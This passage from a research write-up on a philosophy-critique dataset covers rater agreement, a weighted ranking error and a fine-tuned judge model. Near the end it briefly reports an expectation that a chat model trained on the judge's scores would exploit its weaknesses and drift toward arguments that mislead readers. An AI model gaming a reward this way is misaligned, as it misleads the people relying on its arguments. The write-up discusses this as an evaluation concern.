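Most of the shift in Cooper's ratings towards the final average happened before she saw any other person's ratings, which suggests that many of the initial differences were slips. She could see ratings from language models while checking, but felt that they helped much less than rereading. The improvement may overstate the value of checking, because she had made many of her first ratings under earlier versions of the instructions, and because her checked ratings influenced the discussion that produced the final average.

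Discussion takes far more time. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, an earlier announcement, reports that all six raters met for about eight hours. That is nearly one person-hour per critique, not counting the time they spent rating.

Most large disagreements came from different readings of the texts or different views on how much detail a critique needs. Some critiques written by language models made a good point but then gave an example that showed no understanding of it, and raters disagreed about how much credit to give. Large differences in correctness ratings often arose because a rater had misjudged the share of true claims, and these were easy to resolve. After discussion, nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less between any two raters. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true still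 agreed closely on its strength, as the project's premise predicts.

Three disagreements remained large. One was over a critique of the position that only interference by others can make people less free, so poverty does not. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, to argue that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper rated the critique 0.35 overall, and the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They differed over how persuasive they found the comparison, which reading the text more closely would not settle.

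In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), Romberg, Maurer and colleagues treat such differences as normal. They argue that an argument can have several valid ratings, and that developers should preserve these instead of averaging them. Only 24 of the 103 datasets they reviewed included individual raters' labels. The results from the 52 critiques suggest that careful rereading and discussion can remove much of the disagreement before a developer has to choose between perspectives. But four of the six people who rated the critiques also wrote the paper reporting those results, and people who work together may share assumptions that other philosophers reject. These researchers accept that different raters could have produced different results.

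### A ranking error that weights mistakes

To score a language model, Cooper and colleagues mainly check whether it puts critiques of the same position in the right order. Large mistakes count for more than small ones. If *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the expert's overall ratings of two critiques and *N* is the number of pairs, the weighted ranking error for one position is

$$E = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{pairs}} |h_i - h_j| \times \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the model ranks the pair correctly} \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if it rates both the same} \\ 1 & \text{if it ranks them the wrong way round} \end{cases}$$

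The final score is the average over all positions. Suppose an expert gives critiques A, B and C overall ratings of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2. The differences are 0.7 between A and B, 0.8 between A and C, and 0.1 between B and C.

| Model's ratings of A, B and C | Mistake | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | None | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 | B and C the wrong way round | 0.1 ÷ 3 = 0.033 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 | A and B the wrong way round | 0.7 ÷ 3 = 0.233 |
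| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Three ties | 0.8 ÷ 3 = 0.267 |

Swapping B and C lowers the score only slightly because the expert barely preferred B and might have reversed the order on another day. The model in the first row gets a perfect score even though its ratings are much too low, so the measure doesn't test whether a rating of 0.9 means an excellent critique.

The researchers posted the paper in July 2026, but its results date from September 2025. Of the models available then, GPT-5 had the lowest error against Cooper's ratings, at 0.080. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.115 and the older GPT-4o 0.146, while random ratings scored 0.173. The margins of error were about 0.02, so the order of the best models is uncertain. Longer reasoning before the rating made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers'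 best guess is that developers had trained these models to reason mainly about mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the training didn't carry over to philosophy.

### A judge trained on a few hundred ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), from the same project, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B to predict the expert ratings. The judge reads a position and a critique, then assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities.

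The judge writes no reasoning, so the researchers needed only the experts' scores to train it. To train a model to reason before rating, they would have needed good written reasoning for each critique, which takes experts much longer to produce. The untrained Qwen model did only slightly worse without written reasoning, with a ranking error of 0.108 instead of 0.100.

An expert who gives a critique 0.3 might have given it 0.4 on another day. The researchers therefore trained the judge to match a bell curve centred on the expert's score. If μ is the score on the digit scale, σ the width of the curve and *p*ₖ the judge's probability for digit *k*, a standard way to write the target *q*ₖ and the loss is

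$$q_k \propto e^{-(k-\mu)^2 / 2\sigma^2} \qquad\qquad L = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k \log p_k$$

If the expert's score corresponds to the digit 3 and σ is 1, the target assigns 40% probability to 3, 24% each to 2 and 4, 5% each to 1 and 5, and almost nothing to the other digits.

| Judge's probabilities | Average digit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same curve, centred on 3 | 3.0 | 1.42 |
| Same curve, centred on 4 | 4.0 | 1.92 |
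| Same curve, centred on 7 | 7.0 | 9.41 |
| 63% on 0, 29% on 9, 1% on each other digit | 3.0 | 4.59 |

The loss is small for a near miss and large for a bad one. In the last row, the judge's prediction is split between worthless and superb, but its average happens to be right. If the loss depended only on the average, this prediction would count as perfect. The method resembles training on vote shares, as Lourie and colleagues did with Reddit users' verdicts. The spread in their data came from real disagreement between people, whereas the researchers here add it to allow for one expert's uncertainty.

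The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways and trained a judge on each training set for three epochs, or passes through the data. Every judge had a lower test error than the untrained model. Training closed about half of the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8. It often brought the judge level with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both Claude models wrote out their reasoning and the researchers averaged their three attempts at each critique.

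Three epochs of training were too few. On one of the five splits, the researchers trained another judge for twelve epochs and also tested it on Mandarin translations.

| Amount of training | Error on English critiques | Error on Mandarin translations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| Three epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| Twelve epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

The longer run halved the error, even though the researchers had set some critiques aside for validation and so trained on only 262, compared with 343 in the shorter run. The judge's fit to its training ratings rose from 0.20 after three epochs to 0.98 after twelve, so it had almost memorised them, but it still improved on critiques it had not seen. This is one run on one split, and the other four splits might gain less.

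At ten minutes each, an expert could produce 343 ratings in about 57 hours. So few ratings probably can't teach a model philosophy. The researchers believe that the model could already judge arguments better than its ratings showed, and that training brought this ability out. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that a few clean examples were often enough for a pretrained text classifier.

### Style or substance?

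Cooper and colleagues warn that a judge could lower its error on their dataset by recognising who wrote a critique instead of assessing the critique's strength. Critiques by language models are mostly weak, while long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong.

Some of the judge's improvement fits this explanation. On one test set, the researchers looked at critiques the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

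| Author of the weak critique | Number | Untrained model's average rating | Untrained model: rated 0.9 or higher | Trained judge: rated 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model overrated weak critiques most when language models had written them, perhaps because such critiques sound fluent and confident. Most of the judge's gain came from rejecting weak critiques, most of which were by language models. But the judge also stopped giving top ratings to weak critiques by people, which a bias against machine writing alone would not explain. Lowering all its ratings would produce the same pattern, but would not improve its ranking error. The researchers had deliberately added model-written critiques that other AI judges overrated or disagreed about, so the untrained model's 29% probably overstates how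 often it would overrate ordinary ones.

Stronger evidence comes from testing the judge on rewritten critiques. It kept its advantage over the untrained model and gave the rewritten critiques almost the same ratings as the originals, so it can't have relied only on particular phrases. Translation into Mandarin changes the wording even more. The judges trained for three epochs did worse than the untrained model on two of the five splits in Mandarin, but the judge trained for longer did almost as well as in English.

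Rewriting and translation do not remove every shortcut, since a long critique with a worked example usually stays long and keeps the example. Researchers could test for this by training a simple model on length and authorship alone, to see how much of the improvement it matches. They could also measure the judge's ranking error only on pairs of human-written critiques of similar length. If the improvement largely disappeared on those pairs, the judge would have learned little about arguments.

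### Good judgement or Cooper's judgement?

Cooper rated nearly every critique, so the judge learned mostly from her ratings and was tested mostly against them. Like the skin model trained and tested on one dermatologist's labels, it could score well by copying Cooper's habits. On the critique about freedom, a judge that matched Cooper exactly would answer 0.35 and get a perfect score, although the three other experts would call that rating far too low.

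Her habits probably do not explain most of the improvement. On the 52 critiques that several people rated, the raters' first ratings had a weighted ranking error of 0.007 to 0.024 against the final average. They disagreed about scores much more than about order. Twelve epochs of training lowered the judge's error by 0.057, more than twice the largest of these errors, so the judge must have learned much that the raters share. The comparison is rough because 52 critiques are a small sample with wide margins of error.

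The existing ratings would allow a better test, because Cooper and Oesterheld have both rated more than 200 critiques. Suppose training on Cooper's ratings lowers a judge's error against her ratings of held-out critiques from 0.11 to 0.05. If its error against Oesterheld's ratings of the same critiques also falls, to about 0.06, the judge has mostly learned judgement that the two share. If that error stays near 0.10, it has mostly learned to imitate Cooper. The researchers have not published this comparison.

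Even a good result would only show that the judge agrees with a small circle of colleagues. A harder test would use new critiques rated by philosophers outside the project, chosen because they disagree with one another about the underlying questions. Such philosophers would be easy to find for the moral questions in the PhilPapers survey. Critiques with mistakes anyone can check, such as an invalid proof, would test part of the judge's skill without relying on anyone's taste.

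The problem remains as the dataset grows. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset held 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, a model's score is now 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' ratings. For more than half of the critiques, that average must be Cooper's rating alone. Because the human ratings are noisy, the researchers estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85, so a model that scored well above that would probably have started to predict the raters' habits. The best models still score well below 85.

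Other researchers have begun to use the dataset as a standard test. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid large gambles and used the critiques to check that the training had not damaged the models' reasoning. Since Cooper supplied most of the ratings, a lower score could mean that a model reasons worse or only that it agrees less with her.

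The judge's developers hope to use it as a reward model, and they expect a chat model trained on its scores to exploit its weaknesses. Cooper's rating habits would then matter more, because training would steer the chat model towards arguments she overrates, much as it led Wen and colleagues' models towards arguments that misled readers.

### Crowd ratings that could come first

The judge had no separate crowd stage. Researchers could add one, because crowd workers have rated tens of thousands of arguments. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) describes the largest collection, which comes from IBM. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) describes another from Grammarly, a company that sells writing software.

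| | IBM | Grammarly | Conceptual arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with ratings | 30,497 | 5,285 | 951 |
| Type of text | One or two sentences on a public controversy | Forum posts and restaurant reviews of 70 to 200 words | Critiques of philosophical and other positions |
| Raters per text | 10 crowd workers | 10 crowd workers, 1 to 3 linguists, or both | Usually 1 expert |
| Main question | Would you recommend a friend use this argument in a speech? | How good are its logic, its persuasiveness and its contribution to the debate? | How far does this refute the position? |

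IBM's workers agreed very little about quality, with an average kappa of 0.12, even though the company had chosen workers who had been reliable on earlier tasks. They probably weren't careless, because the same workers had a kappa of 0.83 when marking whether each argument was for or against the proposal.

Gretz and colleagues turned the ten yes-or-no answers into a score by giving more weight to workers who tended to agree with others. If a worker with a reliability of 0.2 says yes and two workers with reliabilities of 0.1 say no, the argument scores 0.5 instead of 0.33. When they split the ten workers into two groups of five, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.42. By the usual formula for combining raters, scores from all ten should correlate at about 2 × 0.42 ÷ 1.42, or 0.59, with scores from another ten. Pooling therefore averages out some of the noise, but it keeps the errors that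 workers share.

Experts and crowd workers both rated 1,138 of the texts in the Grammarly collection, so their ratings can be compared. The experts had advanced degrees in linguistics and were not experts on philosophy. Agreement on overall quality between the average linguist and the average crowd worker, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.53 for answers on a question-and-answer site, 0.33 for restaurant reviews and only 0.19 for posts on debate forums, which are the closest of the three to philosophical critiques.

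Some of that gap may be noise in the linguists' own ratings. One debate post defended censorship on the grounds that free speech might lead people to challenge "Our Leader's beliefs". Three linguists rated its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2 out of 5, and their ratings differed mainly because they disagreed about whether the writer was joking. Romberg and colleagues analysed patterns of disagreement in four datasets of rated arguments and concluded that researchers need to choose their raters carefully.

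Crowds do better on simpler questions. For *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (2018), crowd workers and two language researchers decided whether sentences contained arguments, but didn't rate how good the arguments were. The pooled labels of seven workers agreed with the researchers' labels at a kappa of 0.723, about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. But that figure excludes sentences whose pooled crowd label was too uncertain.

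### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a model on crowd ratings of arguments and then fine-tuned it on experts' ratings. Lauscher and colleagues came closest. They trained BERT on IBM's crowd ratings, then on the Grammarly ratings, and compared it with a model trained only on the Grammarly ratings. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the Grammarly ratings of overall quality.

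| Training | Questions and answers | Debates | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM only | 0.392 | 0.317 | 0.154 |
| Grammarly only | 0.681 | 0.562 | 0.633 |
| IBM, then Grammarly | 0.666 | 0.543 | 0.568 |

The IBM stage made all three results worse. Lauscher and colleagues also tested logic, persuasiveness and contribution to the debate separately, which gives 12 results in all. The IBM stage improved only two, both for persuasiveness, and lowered the correlation by 0.024 on average. It did the most harm on restaurant reviews, which resemble IBM's arguments least. The gains in persuasiveness make sense, because IBM asked workers whether they would recommend using an argument in a speech.

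This experiment does not settle whether training on crowd labels first would help the philosophy judge. Its second stage used about 2,900 texts, whereas forum votes helped Anthropic's and Alibaba's reward models most when the second stage had far fewer labels. Most of the Grammarly ratings also came from crowd workers, so the experiment mainly tested whether training on one crowd's ratings helps a model learn another's.

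A researcher could run a proper test with the Grammarly data. Crowd workers alone rated 2,234 of the texts, linguists alone rated 1,913, and both groups rated the other 1,138. The researcher could train a model on the crowd's 2,234, fine-tune it on 300 of the linguists' 1,913, and compare it with a model trained only on those 300, scoring both against the linguists' ratings of the shared texts. Repeating this with 50, 300 and 1,900 expert ratings would show whether a crossover occurs like the one in the news text.

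Training on crowd labels first could easily make a model worse at rating philosophical arguments. The untrained Qwen model's main weakness was overrating fluent, confident critiques that lacked substance. Crowd workers who spend a few seconds on each argument may well do the same, and training on the expert ratings would then have more to correct. For example, the critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise is wrong, but it is short and clear, so many workers would probably recommend it to a friend.
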